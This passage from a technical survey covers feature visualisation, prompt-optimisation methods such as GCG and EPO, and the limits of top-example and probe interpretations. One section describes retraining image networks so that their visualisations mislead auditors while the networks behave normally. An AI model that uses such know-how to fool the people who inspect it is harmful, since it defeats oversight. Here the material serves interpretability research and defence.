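instead of η Jᵀw. Multiplying by C amplifies changes that are common in photographs, such as broad patches of light and colour, and damps rare ones, such as pixel-level noise. *Feature Visualization* approximates this by describing the image as a sum of waves (its Fourier transform), scaling the waves so that every frequency has equal energy, and removing the correlations between colours.

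The new coordinates do not change which image has the highest score, but they do change the steps gradient ascent takes. The authors could not tell whether this also changes the image it eventually reaches or only gets it there faster. The distinction may not matter much in practice. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving for as long as the authors ran it, so anyone who stops after a fixed number of steps gets an image that depends on the steps taken.

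A stronger constraint is to search only among images that a learned generator can produce. These visualisations look the most like photographs, but a viewer can't easily tell which details the network responded to and which the generator added. If the generator could only reproduce its training images, synthesis would be equivalent to searching that dataset.

*Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced MACO, a method that restricts the image without a learned generator. Each wave in an image's Fourier transform has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). MACO keeps all the magnitudes constant and optimises only the phases. Erhan and colleagues had fixed only the image's total magnitude, so the optimiser could put most of it into fine patterns, which MACO prevents by fixing each frequency's share. The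 paper reports better visualisations than earlier methods on its own benchmark, including for large, recent networks where those methods had struggled. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) illustrates the difference with images for the class "white shark".

But natural magnitudes don't guarantee a natural image, because an image with a photograph's magnitudes and random phases looks like cloudy noise. Hamblin and colleagues combined MACO's coordinates with random crops and added noise, so they still relied on random transformations like those in *Feature Visualization*.

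### Using a probe to guide the synthesis

Many neurons respond to several kinds of image. A grocery-store neuron, for instance, may respond to both the outside and the inside of a shop. An image synthesised to activate such a neuron tends to show only one kind, or a nonsensical mixture. *Feature Visualization* addressed this by synthesising several images at once and rewarding differences between them, which revealed that one neuron responds to many types of ball. This method does not let the experimenter choose which types appear.

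Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, used a linear probe to guide the synthesis of images that activate a neuron. Their method, faceted feature visualisation, starts with a collection of images on a theme, such as faces, buildings or written text. The experimenter trains a probe on a lower layer to distinguish these images from ordinary photographs, then uses the probe's weights to push the image synthesised for a higher neuron towards the theme.

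Let g(x) be the lower layer's activation vector and f the rest of the computation, which turns that vector into the neuron's activation. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* gives the objective as

f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

where w is the probe's weight vector, ∇f is the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to the lower layer, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The first term rewards activating the neuron. The second rewards activity in the lower layer that both fits the theme and contributes to the neuron.

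A simpler objective would leave out the gradient and maximise f(g(x)) + w · g(x), but in practice Goh and colleagues got much worse images that way. They believe the gradient acts as a filter that reduces the weight of lower-layer activity irrelevant to the neuron. The linear case supports this. If the neuron's activation is v · g, the simpler objective is (v + w) · g. An image of a face could then raise it without activating the neuron at all, through lower-layer neurons that have a large weight in w and zero weight in v. With the filter, the objective becomes

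Σᵢ vᵢ(1 + wᵢ) gᵢ

A lower-layer neuron with vᵢ = 0 now contributes nothing, even if it fits the theme well. The probe can only strengthen or weaken the target neuron's existing connections.

The resulting input differs from both the neuron's strongest input and the probe's. In the linear case, it is the strongest input for a third direction, whose entries are vᵢ(1 + wᵢ). A clear face in such an image shows that the neuron can respond to something face-like, but the preference for faces came from the probe. Finding the probe's own strongest inputs would require maximising w · g(x) alone, as researchers have done for image probes in experiments described later.

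### Searching over text

Gradient ascent works on images because pixel values can change by small amounts. It can't be applied directly to tokens, which are discrete. Language models turn each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and an optimiser can adjust those numbers smoothly. But the result usually lies between the embeddings of real tokens, and Thompson and colleagues note that replacing it with the nearest real token can lose most of the activation.

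Current methods use the gradient to suggest which tokens to replace, then test the suggestions. Let E(a) be the embedding of the present token a, and let q be the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding at that position. Replacing a with another token b should change the score by roughly

(E(b) − E(a)) · q

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 12-token prompt has about 600,000 possible single-token replacements. One backward pass estimates how much each would change the score, while testing them all directly would take 600,000 forward passes. The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly from E(a) to E(b), which is a large jump for a nonlinear network, so the most promising replacements still need testing.

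Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method from research on attacking language models, repeats this process and keeps the best prompt each time. It produces gibberish, because nothing in the objective favours readable text. Thompson and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for text that a language model finds improbable:

objective = score − λ × (average cross-entropy per token)

Cross-entropy here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. No single λ suits every feature, so their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), keeps eight prompts at once and uses a different λ for each. In their experiments on the language model Pythia-12B, the steps were:

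1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens each.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient to choose the 512 most promising tokens at every position.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token at random with one of these candidates, and run all 256 variants through the model.
4. For each of the eight values of λ, keep the variant with the highest objective.
5. Repeat 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all prompts except one, to help the search leave dead ends.

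For the neuron that responds to "for example", the strongest prompt that EPO found gave an activation of about 10.2. Another prompt, which reads much more like ordinary text and ends in "so for example", gave about 7.3. Some strong prompts combined several triggers, such as "ie" and "example" side by side, which people seldom write. At the same cross-entropy as typical text, EPO's prompts gave activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. But across 60 runs from different random prompts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could have missed the neuron's strongest inputs.

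Thompson and colleagues also tested EPO on arbitrary directions, which is closer to testing a probe. They drew 50 random directions at each of seven layers and compared EPO's prompts with the best matches in 100 million tokens of the Pile. EPO reached the highest scores when there was no limit on cross-entropy, but the dataset search scored slightly higher when they kept only prompts about as probable as ordinary text. EPO's advantage on these directions therefore came from prompts that were less probable than ordinary text.

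Cardoso and colleagues tested how well the gradient predicts useful token replacements, using features from sparse autoencoders on the language model Gemma 2 2B. Among the candidates that GCG sampled from the gradient's top choices, lower-ranked tokens improved the prompt almost as often as higher-ranked ones. But the largest improvements came disproportionately from the highest-ranked tokens, so the gradient was noisy but still informative. It systematically undervalued some tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting. Results also depended on the starting prompt, and even runs from the same prompt ended at quite different activations.

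Cardoso and colleagues' method, ADAPT, first builds several groups of prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, without using gradients. It then alternates between gradient-guided replacements and replacements sampled from the model's predictions. It keeps the groups separate so that one early success does not dominate the search. On 486 SAE features, ADAPT found a higher activation than GCG for 70% and a higher activation than EPO for 79%. GCG found a higher activation than EPO for 63%. Cardoso and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that much of EPO's search went to readable variants of one prompt, while their version of GCG optimised six prompts independently.

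Readability may matter less than Thompson and colleagues assumed. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG lowered the activations it reached and did not significantly change how well three raters could recognise the feature in its prompts. The test used SAE features, which tend to respond to one thing, so the finding may not hold for a neuron or probe direction that responds to several. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for modifying text to activate a chosen feature, still treats fluency as a goal. According to Cardoso and colleagues, one of its two extensions of EPO uses a language model to propose new variants of the prompts, and the other keeps the most active tokens and uses a second model to rewrite the text around them.

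### What a perfect optimiser returns

Even a search that always found the highest-scoring input would not generally find one whose activation vector points along w. A single linear layer is enough to show this. Suppose h = Wx, where W is a matrix of weights. The score is

w · h = w · (Wx) = (Wᵀw) · x

so the layer and the probe together act like a single first-layer unit, whose best input of a given length points along its weights, Wᵀw. Passing x = Wᵀw through the layer gives the activation vector

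h = WWᵀw

This points along w only if w is an eigenvector of WWᵀ.

The car and road example has this form. Let x₁ be the amount of car in an image and x₂ the amount of road, each measured relative to its average. The first neuron responds to both and the second only to road, so W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. With the probe's weights w = (1, −1), the score equals x₁. The best input is Wᵀw = (1, 0), a car with an average amount of road. Its activation vector is also (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from w.

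The input x = (2, −1), which has more car and less road than average, makes the activation vector point along w and scores 2. A pure car input of the same length, √5, scores √5, or about 2.24. Requiring the activation vector to point along w therefore lowers the score.

The direction WWᵀw is also an activation pattern. If the inputs are white noise, with independent entries of variance 1, their covariance matrix is the identity and the covariance of the activations is WWᵀ. Multiplying that covariance by w gives the activation vector of the optimised input. An optimiser with a limit on the input's length therefore finds an input whose activations are the pattern for white noise, whatever data the network was meant to process.

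Real inputs have some other covariance C. The activations then have covariance WCWᵀ, and the pattern is WCWᵀw, produced by the input CWᵀw. In photographs where car and road each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.5, this input is (1, 0.5). If the data are Gaussian, the top photographs will on average have half a unit of extra road for every unit of extra car. Their activations move along (1.5, 0.5), which is 63 degrees from w:

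| Search | Input favoured (car, road) | Direction of activation | Angle from w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis with fixed input length | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 45° |
| Search through photographs | (1, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | 63° |

This example favours synthesis because the probe does not respond to road, and only the synthesised input leaves road out. *Feature Visualization* argues more generally that optimisation can separate what causes a neuron to respond from what merely accompanies the cause.

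The remedies for noisy images lose some of this advantage. In a linear layer, gradient ascent in the Fourier coordinates moves the image along CWᵀw. If C were the exact covariance of the photographs, this would be the same direction as the top photographs, and the synthesised car would again appear with a road. In practice, the Fourier coordinates capture only correlations between pixels and between colours, not between objects, so they restore smooth shading rather than roads. MACO would produce a third image, with the phases of Wᵀw and magnitudes fixed beforehand.

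Part of this also holds for deep networks. At the best image of a given length, the gradient Jᵀw must be parallel to the image, because otherwise rotating the image slightly would raise the score. If the network consists only of weights, pooling and ReLUs (units that set negative values to zero), with no added constants, h(x) = Jx. The activation vector of the best image is therefore proportional to JJᵀw, with J taken at that image. The formula is the same as before, but J now describes the network only near one unusual input. JJᵀ may be very different from the covariance of activations over real data, so the activation vector could differ from both w and the pattern.

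### Optimised images and linear receptive fields in the mouse

Neuroscientists have compared the linear receptive fields of living neurons with the images that excite those neurons most. A neuron's linear receptive field is the set of pixel weights that best predicts its response to an image. If the neuron were linear, its most exciting image at a given contrast would look like its receptive field. In the primary visual cortex, the classical expectation is a Gabor pattern, a small patch of parallel light and dark stripes that fades at the edges.

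Walker, Sinz, Cobos and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, looked for the images that most excite individual neurons in mice. On the first day, they showed a mouse natural images for half a second each and recorded the responses of neurons in its primary visual cortex. They then trained a convolutional network to predict those responses. The network had three layers shared by all the neurons and a separate linear stage for each one. Overnight, they used activation maximisation on the network to synthesise a most exciting image for each neuron, and also calculated the best image according to a linear model. The next day, they showed the mouse both sets of images while recording from the same neurons.

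*Inception in visual cortex*, the preprint of the study, reports that the neurons responded significantly more strongly to the images from the deep model than to those from the linear one. Many of the most exciting images did not look like Gabor patterns. Medical Xpress (2019) quotes one of the researchers as saying that the best images for some neurons were checkerboards or sharp corners instead of simple edges. The second day's recordings rule out the possibility that the optimiser had only exploited errors in the model.

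This does not mean that the linear receptive fields were measured badly. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* (2025) reports Gabor-like linear receptive fields for 14,504 neurons in the same area of the mouse brain. A linear fit describes how a neuron's response changes on average over all the images shown, and the most exciting image describes where the response peaks. In a nonlinear neuron these can be far apart. Suppose a neuron's response to two image features a and b is

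r = a + ½b²

and that a and b vary independently as standard Gaussians. The best linear fit gives a weight of 1 to a and 0 to b, because positive and negative values of b raise the response equally. Yet among inputs of length 3, the strongest are (1, 2.83) and (1, −2.83), which give a response of 5. The input along the linear weights, (3, 0), gives only 3. The two directions are about 71 degrees apart, and the strongest inputs consist mostly of a feature to which the linear fit gives no weight.

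The example also has two inputs that excite the neuron most, which differ only in the sign of b, so a single optimised image would show only one of them. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* uses the same cycle of recording, modelling and synthesis to study such invariances, which are changes to an image that leave a neuron's response the same.

A linear receptive field predicts a neuron's activity from pixels, whereas a probe predicts a concept from the activity of many neurons. So the mismatch in the mouse has a different cause from the one in the linear layer, where w and the activation vector of the best input differed because the neurons shared inputs, even though every step was linear. Both effects apply to a probe on a deep layer, because its weights compensate for correlations between neurons and its score is a nonlinear function of the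 pixels.

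## How much do the strongest inputs tell us about a feature?

When a probe direction and its strongest inputs seem to describe different things, either the probe or the inputs may be misleading. A synthesised image may show only how a network behaves on synthesised images, and the top examples from a dataset cover a tiny part of what a neuron responds to. These problems affect probe directions as well as neurons.

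### Networks built to give misleading visualisations

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose synthesised images have nothing to do with their normal behaviour. They started from Inception-V1, an image classifier, and an output unit F that responds to feathers. They wanted a unit that would respond to feathers in photographs but produce a picture of a donut under activation maximisation. To get one, they trained a small classifier E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for images at any stage of synthesis. They then combined it with the feather unit and a donut unit D, so that the new unit computes

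A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The optimiser therefore follows only the gradient of the donut unit.

Geirhos and colleagues repeated this circuit for every output unit, so they could shuffle the visualisations of the whole layer or replace them with the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the added classifier was right 99.5% of the time.

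Their second method needs no classifier. Synthesised images usually activate a unit much more strongly than photographs do, so they added filters that stay at zero until the activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. This gave all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 almost the same visualisation and left the network's accuracy unchanged.

An inspector could notice these extra parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, instead retrained the existing weights without adding any units. Let q be the current image in the optimiser's coordinates and q* the picture that the attacker wants it to find. Between the optimiser's starting noise and q*, the retraining pushes the neuron's activation towards

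C − (γ/2)‖q* − q‖²

where C and γ are constants. The gradient is γ(q* − q), which points straight at q*. Each step of size ε leaves a fraction 1 − εγ of the remaining distance, so if εγ is 0.1, only about 0.5% of the distance remains after 50 steps. A second part of the training objective keeps the activations on real images close to their original values. The two aims conflict less than one might expect, because the optimiser's path lies well away from photographs.

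In one experiment, researchers retrained ResNet-50 so that the visualisation of its "wolf spider" neuron took on the eyes and fur pattern of a Dalmatian. The network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the neuron still detected wolf spiders with an AUROC of 1.00. The visualisation only partly imitated the target picture. Its similarity to that picture, measured with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, rose from 0.53 to 0.69.

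In another experiment, Bareeva and colleagues used a direction of the kind that a simple probe finds, the difference of class means for "assault rifle" in CLIP's image encoder. They retrained the encoder so that this direction's visualisation looked like a gentoo penguin. The visualisation's similarity to the target picture rose from 0.60 to 0.88, but the direction still detected assault rifles in photographs with an AUROC of 1.00. An auditor who saw the penguin might wrongly conclude that the probe had failed.

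The top photographs changed much less. The overlaps that Bareeva and colleagues report imply that about 91 of the 100 strongest test images for the rifle direction were the same before and after the retraining. For the spider neuron, about 72 were the same, although a photograph of a Dalmatian became the strongest. They recommend checking synthesised images against the strongest natural ones. This is sensible, but Geirhos and colleagues point out that other researchers have manipulated natural examples as well.

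### Synthesised images in ordinary networks

These attacks show that a visualisation can be unrelated to a unit's normal behaviour, but most networks have not been tampered with. Geirhos and colleagues therefore looked for a similar mismatch in an unmodified Inception-V1. They chose output units because it is known what these should respond to, such as cats for the "cat" unit. If the synthesised image for that unit contains the features the network uses to recognise cats in photographs, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as those photographs do.

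For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for synthesised images and those for photographs of the same class. They scaled the results so that 1 is the typical similarity of two photographs of the same class and 0 is the typical similarity of two photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the synthesised images scored close to 0. In those layers, a synthesised cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

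The comparison may be slightly biased against the synthesised images, because photographs of cats also share sofas, grass and other surroundings that a good visualisation of "cat" would leave out. But surroundings seem unlikely to explain a similarity near zero across so many layers, including those that respond to parts of objects. The synthesised image could produce activations very different from those used to train a probe on one of these layers.

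Geirhos and colleagues also asked what one could infer from perfect visualisations, which would show exactly which inputs give a function its highest and lowest values, and what those values are. They proved that, for neural networks in general, this information can't guarantee better predictions for other inputs than always guessing the midpoint between the two values. It can't even guarantee correctly judging whether a new input's value is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

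This holds even for linear functions of two or more inputs. Let a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and consider

f = 0.99a + 0.01b

g = 0.01a + 0.99b

The functions f and g both have a maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0), so their visualisations are identical. But at (1, 0), f is 0.99 and g is 0.01.

The example depends on how we limit the inputs. If we fix the length of the input instead of the range of each entry, the best input is a multiple of the weights and distinguishes f from g. The theorem also concerns only guarantees that hold for every function of a given type, so visualisations could still be informative about the functions that networks usually learn. Experiments would have to test this.

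### Do synthesised images help people predict activations?

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested a common argument for synthesised images, that they isolate what causes a unit to respond. Someone who knows the cause should be able to predict how the unit's response changes when part of an image is hidden.

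Researchers took photographs that strongly activate a unit in Inception-V1 and made two copies of each. They covered part of each copy with a grey or coloured square, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where it left the activation highest in the other. Participants chose the copy that they thought activated the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Four groups also saw nine reference images for the unit: synthesised images, the photographs that activate it most, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except for the most important patch. A fifth group saw no reference images.

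Each group had 50 online participants. The groups that saw synthesised images, natural photographs or a mix of the two were each right 67% of the time. The blurred group scored 66% and the group without references 60%, with margins of 3 or 4 percentage points on all these averages. The two lead authors also took the test and did only slightly better, scoring 69% with synthesised images, 73% with natural ones and 62% with none.

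Most of this performance didn't require knowing anything about the unit. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was more visible gave 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square covered the less varied patch of the photograph. An earlier study by the same group used a simpler task, in which people judged which of two different photographs activated a unit more. Natural examples helped more than synthesised ones in that task, and Zimmermann and colleagues found the same with online participants.

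The small benefit of references may partly reflect the design. Every photograph in the test was itself one of the unit's strongest inputs, so even people without references saw an example of what activates it. Fixed-size squares are also a crude way to remove a feature. Some units were much easier to predict than others, so synthesised images could still be very informative for certain units, but the test gives no reason to trust them over photographs when the two disagree.

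Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisation for exploration, where it can suggest what a unit might detect, but advise against using it alone to confirm such a hypothesis. They also recommend examining dataset examples alongside the synthesised images, as Olah and colleagues advised in work after *Feature Visualization*.

### The other 99% of a neuron's inputs

Dataset examples have the advantage of being real inputs, but someone who looks at the top 15 or 100 sees very little of a neuron's range. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much this matters. They set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on every image in the ImageNet validation set. (For them a neuron is a whole channel, averaged over positions in the image.) They then added up the size of the changes,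 whether good or bad, and calculated what share came from the images that activated the neuron most:

| Most activating images | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last block | Share of effect, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
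| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The 100 strongest images have, on average, between seven and eight times the effect of a typical image, but there are so few of them that 98.5% of the neuron's effect comes from the rest.

A neuron's strongest inputs can be misleading because its weaker activations are sometimes for different things. One neuron in the last block is roughly consistent, responding to birds over most of its range, although the kinds of birds change with the strength of the activation. Another, neuron 136, responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but its lower activations are mainly for dogs and similar animals. A dog probe could reasonably give this neuron a large weight, but anyone who checked that weight against the neuron's top images would suspect a mistake, because those images show ski slopes.

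Oikarinen and Weng propose describing a neuron over its whole range by a weighted sum of concepts. For example, the predicted activation for an image x could be

s(x) = w₁ P(dog | x) + w₂ P(snow | x)

where P is the probability that the image shows the concept. They describe this as the inverse of a linear probe, because it predicts a neuron from concepts instead of a concept from neurons.

Oikarinen and Weng compared descriptions by using each one to predict a neuron's activations on new images. For neurons near the output of ResNet-50, their best method's predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations. The best of three earlier methods, which concentrate on the highest activations, reached 0.19. They also ran a harder test, replacing the neurons' real activations with the predictions. On a scale where 0 means no better than using the neuron's average and 1 means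 a perfect substitute, the new method scored 0.07 and the best earlier one scored 0.02. So even the better descriptions miss most of what these neurons contribute. Oikarinen and Weng suspect that many neurons have no short description.

### One direction, several apparent meanings

Top examples also depend on the dataset, and they can differ greatly from one dataset to another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model, using four collections of sentences. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described historical events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels had characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each collection alone would have supported a confident but different label for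 the neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how common this is by showing annotators groups of ten sentences and asking whether the sentences had something in common. The annotators did not know whether a group contained top examples or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the groups for neurons, 82% of the groups for random directions, and 14% of the groups of random sentences. The result for random directions agrees with what Szegedy and colleagues saw in images. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

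Bolukbasi and colleagues identify three causes. First, each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, and a linear classifier could tell the collections apart with high accuracy. The sentences furthest along a given direction therefore come from different places in each collection. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together. The top sentences for a direction often share a topic because they are neighbours at the edge of the data, even if the topic does not become more common along the direction as a whole. Third, some annotators found patterns much more readily than others.

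A few unusual sentences also appear among the strongest inputs for many neurons. In the Quora questions, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places across all neurons. But the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these outliers, and even the furthest 10%.

Under the formula for activation patterns, one direction could also acquire several meanings if neurons covary differently across datasets. Suppose w = (1, 0), so that only the first of two neurons affects the score, and that in two datasets both neurons have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their covariance is 0.5 in the first dataset and −0.5 in the second. If the activations are Gaussian, inputs that score 3 have an average activation vector of (3, 1.5) in the first dataset and (3, −1.5) in the second, which are 53 degrees apart. The second neuron's feature would be unusually strong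 in the first dataset's top examples and unusually weak in the second's, even though w gives that neuron zero weight.

There is still evidence that the directions are meaningful. For each neuron and collection, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five equal groups by activation, then checked whether each of 915 common words became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, depending on the collection, compared with 1.7% by chance. For 1.9% of pairs, the word's frequency changed steadily in all four collections. If the collections were independent, this would happen by chance for about one in 13 million pairs.

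Such trends can be hard to see in a list of top examples. If a direction combines ten concepts, its ten strongest sentences might each show a different one, and a reader would find no pattern. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. The same advice applies to probes, because the direction found by a probe trained and inspected on one dataset may have its apparent meaning only in that dataset.

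### What stops a feature from responding?

Even a complete list of strong inputs shows only what raises a feature's activation. The top image for the car probe with weights (1, −1) is a car, which does not reveal that the probe subtracts the road signal.

Hamblin and colleagues argue that the lowest-scoring images are a poor guide to a neuron, because after a ReLU the rest of the network can't distinguish a slightly negative activation from a very negative one. These images also tend to look unrelated to the highest-scoring ones. In one experiment, people who saw a neuron's strongest images could predict which images inhibited it most for neurons in the first layer of an image network, but not in later layers. The ReLU argument matters less for a probe, since its score can go below zero without losing information.

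One proposal is to look for maximally tense images, which strongly excite and strongly inhibit a feature at the same time. The method multiplies each activation in an earlier layer by the gradient of the feature with respect to that activation, then adds up the positive and negative products separately. In a tense image both totals are large, and they may nearly cancel.

For a linear probe, the products are the weights times the activations. An empty road with h = (2, 2) excites the car probe by 2 and inhibits it by 2, so its score is 0. A wider road with h = (5, 5) also scores 0, but with excitation and inhibition of 5 each. Neither image would appear among the highest- or lowest-scoring ones. Yet the second shows most clearly what the negative weight does, because without that weight the probe would score the image 5 and misclassify the road as a car.

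Hamblin and colleagues demonstrate the method on a neuron that detects curves. Some of its tense images contain a curve in the preferred orientation in one place and an inhibiting curve elsewhere. In others, excitation and inhibition come from the same spot, and these images are harder to interpret.

Superposition creates a further difficulty, because an unrelated feature can excite and inhibit the target just by sharing neurons with it. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to calculate the absolute values of six numbers. Each number affected only its own output when the network had 12 hidden neurons, but with fewer, numbers also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the two effects largely cancelled. In the deeper layers of Inception-V1, many neurons had the same tense images, although their strongest images were almost all different. Some of those tense images probably result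 from interference between features rather than from inhibition that the neuron's function requires.

### A feature's inputs and its effects

The inputs that most activate a direction depend only on the part of the network that computes h(x), and would stay the same if every later layer were replaced. Those later layers determine what happens when the direction becomes more active, so a list of top inputs cannot establish what a feature does.

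*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model feature that is active mainly on text about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes the model more likely to write about war, because the feature promotes "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who saw only the top inputs would call it a business feature and wouldn't expect steering with it to produce text about war.

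They compared three ways to describe features automatically. The usual one gives a language model the texts that most activate the feature and asks what they have in common. The second needs no texts. It applies the model's final normalisation step to the feature's direction v, then multiplies by the matrix W that the model uses to turn its last activations into a score for each token:

token scores = W · LayerNorm(v)

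If the feature acted directly on the output, it would most promote the tokens with the highest scores and most suppress those with the lowest. The third method amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 random pieces of text and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, a language model then turns the list of tokens into a description.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested the descriptions on thousands of neurons and SAE features in four language models. For the input test, another model used each description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The description passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. For the output test, a judge model read three sets of text, each generated with a different feature amplified, and had to pick the set that fitted the description. A random guess would be right a third of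 the time.

Descriptions based on the strongest inputs did better on the input test, and those based on outputs did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining all three kinds of information beat each single method on both tests, except on the input test for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The best results there came from a refined version of the strongest-input method, which generates several descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations. Strong inputs are still good evidence of what activates a feature if someone tests the resulting description on other inputs. A probe's label is also a claim about inputs, so the probe's strongest inputs are more relevant to the label than its effects are.

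Descriptions based on a feature's top inputs often agree with those based on its token scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues read and compared both descriptions for 100 SAE features that had passed both tests. The two were similar in 41% of cases. In 23%, the description based on token scores was a more general version of the one based on top inputs, and in another 23% the two described different aspects that made sense together. In the remaining 13%, they had no clear relation.

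Output descriptions can also help find inputs that a dataset search missed. In some SAEs for Gemma-2, up to 29% of features never activated on any text in the dataset used to study them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these "dead" features and built prompts from the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream (the running total of activations that passes from layer to layer) and 9% of those in the layers that add to it. In nearly three quarters of the successful cases, the prompt was a single token after the beginning-of-text marker.

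## What do probes trained on image networks respond to most strongly?

Probes trained on photographs often respond to a concept's usual surroundings as well as to the concept. For example, the car probe of Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also responded to road and vegetation. They call such surroundings spurious correlations, meaning features that predict the concept but are not necessary for it. Other researchers removed most of these correlations by inserting concepts into images, but found that the probe's weights still point away from the change that the concept makes to the activations.

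### Probes that never saw their concept

To measure how much probes rely on spurious correlations, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used the probes described earlier that were trained without any examples of their concept. Each of these "false-positive probes" was trained to distinguish 50 images that the ordinary probe had wrongly classified as containing the concept from the ordinary probe's 50 negatives. On average, the false-positive probes detected the real objects almost as accurately as the ordinary probes.

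The false-positive probe for cars was trained on images labeled as having no cars, so whatever made it accurate must also occur in images without cars, or in images whose labels missed one. The wrongly accepted images suggest that sky mattered for buildings, and roads and buildings for cars. For dogs, the probe seemed to have picked up features of living animals in general. This error is less worrying, because features like fur and paws are part of what a dog looks like, even though cats have them too. An accurate false-positive probe therefore doesn't always mean that the ordinary probe relied on the background.

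The mean cosine of 0.62 between the two kinds of probe is weaker evidence. It is higher than the largest cosine between ordinary probes for two different objects, which was 0.54, for "countertop" and "toilet". But the ordinary and false-positive probes for an object shared the same 50 negatives, and this alone makes their directions more similar. Suppose each probe is a difference of means and sampling noise dominates the averages. If a and b are the averages of the two sets of positives and n is the average of the shared negatives, the two directions are a − n and b − n. When a, b and n are independent noise vectors of equal length, the dot product of the directions is about n · n, and each direction has a squared length of about 2(n · n). Their cosine is then about 0.5, even though the two sets of positives have nothing in common. Real averages also contain signal, so the effect is probably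 smaller, but a fairer comparison would use separate negatives.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tried to remove the spurious part of a probe. They took the ordinary probe direction w and subtracted its component along the false-positive probe's direction u, with both scaled to length 1:

w′ = w − (w · u) u

At the average cosine of 0.62, the subtraction leaves w′ with 78% of the length of w. The image synthesised for the ordinary car probe seemed to contain vegetation and pieces of road, which were much less prominent in the image for w′. The subtraction reportedly tended to make the concept clearer for most probes.

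### What the images and heat maps show

For comparison, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained other probes on segmentation masks, which mark the area of an image that the object covers. They adjusted each probe's weights until the weighted sum of the activations at each cell of the 7-by-7 grid predicted whether that cell lay inside the mask. The approach resembles that of *Net2Vec* (2018), Fong and Vedaldi's early study of how the filters, or channels, of image networks encode concepts. According to Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, Fong and Vedaldi also argued for viewing images from several parts of the activation range, so that extreme inputs do not dominate.

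The photographs that most strongly activated the segmentation probe for cars showed shiny metal instead of street scenes. Images synthesised for six objects showed a similar difference, with less water around boats, less road around cars, and less grass or hay around horses for segmentation probes than for ordinary ones. The images for ordinary probes also contained exaggerated features of the object itself, so these probes had learned the object along with its surroundings.

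Both searches maximised the cosine between h and w, not the score w · h, so they found the images whose activations are closest in direction to the probe.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found the top-ranked photographs less useful for spotting spurious correlations than synthesised images or heat maps. This may be partly because the researchers ranked only photographs that contained the object. The heat maps supported the synthesised images in this case, though there are good reasons to distrust such images in general.

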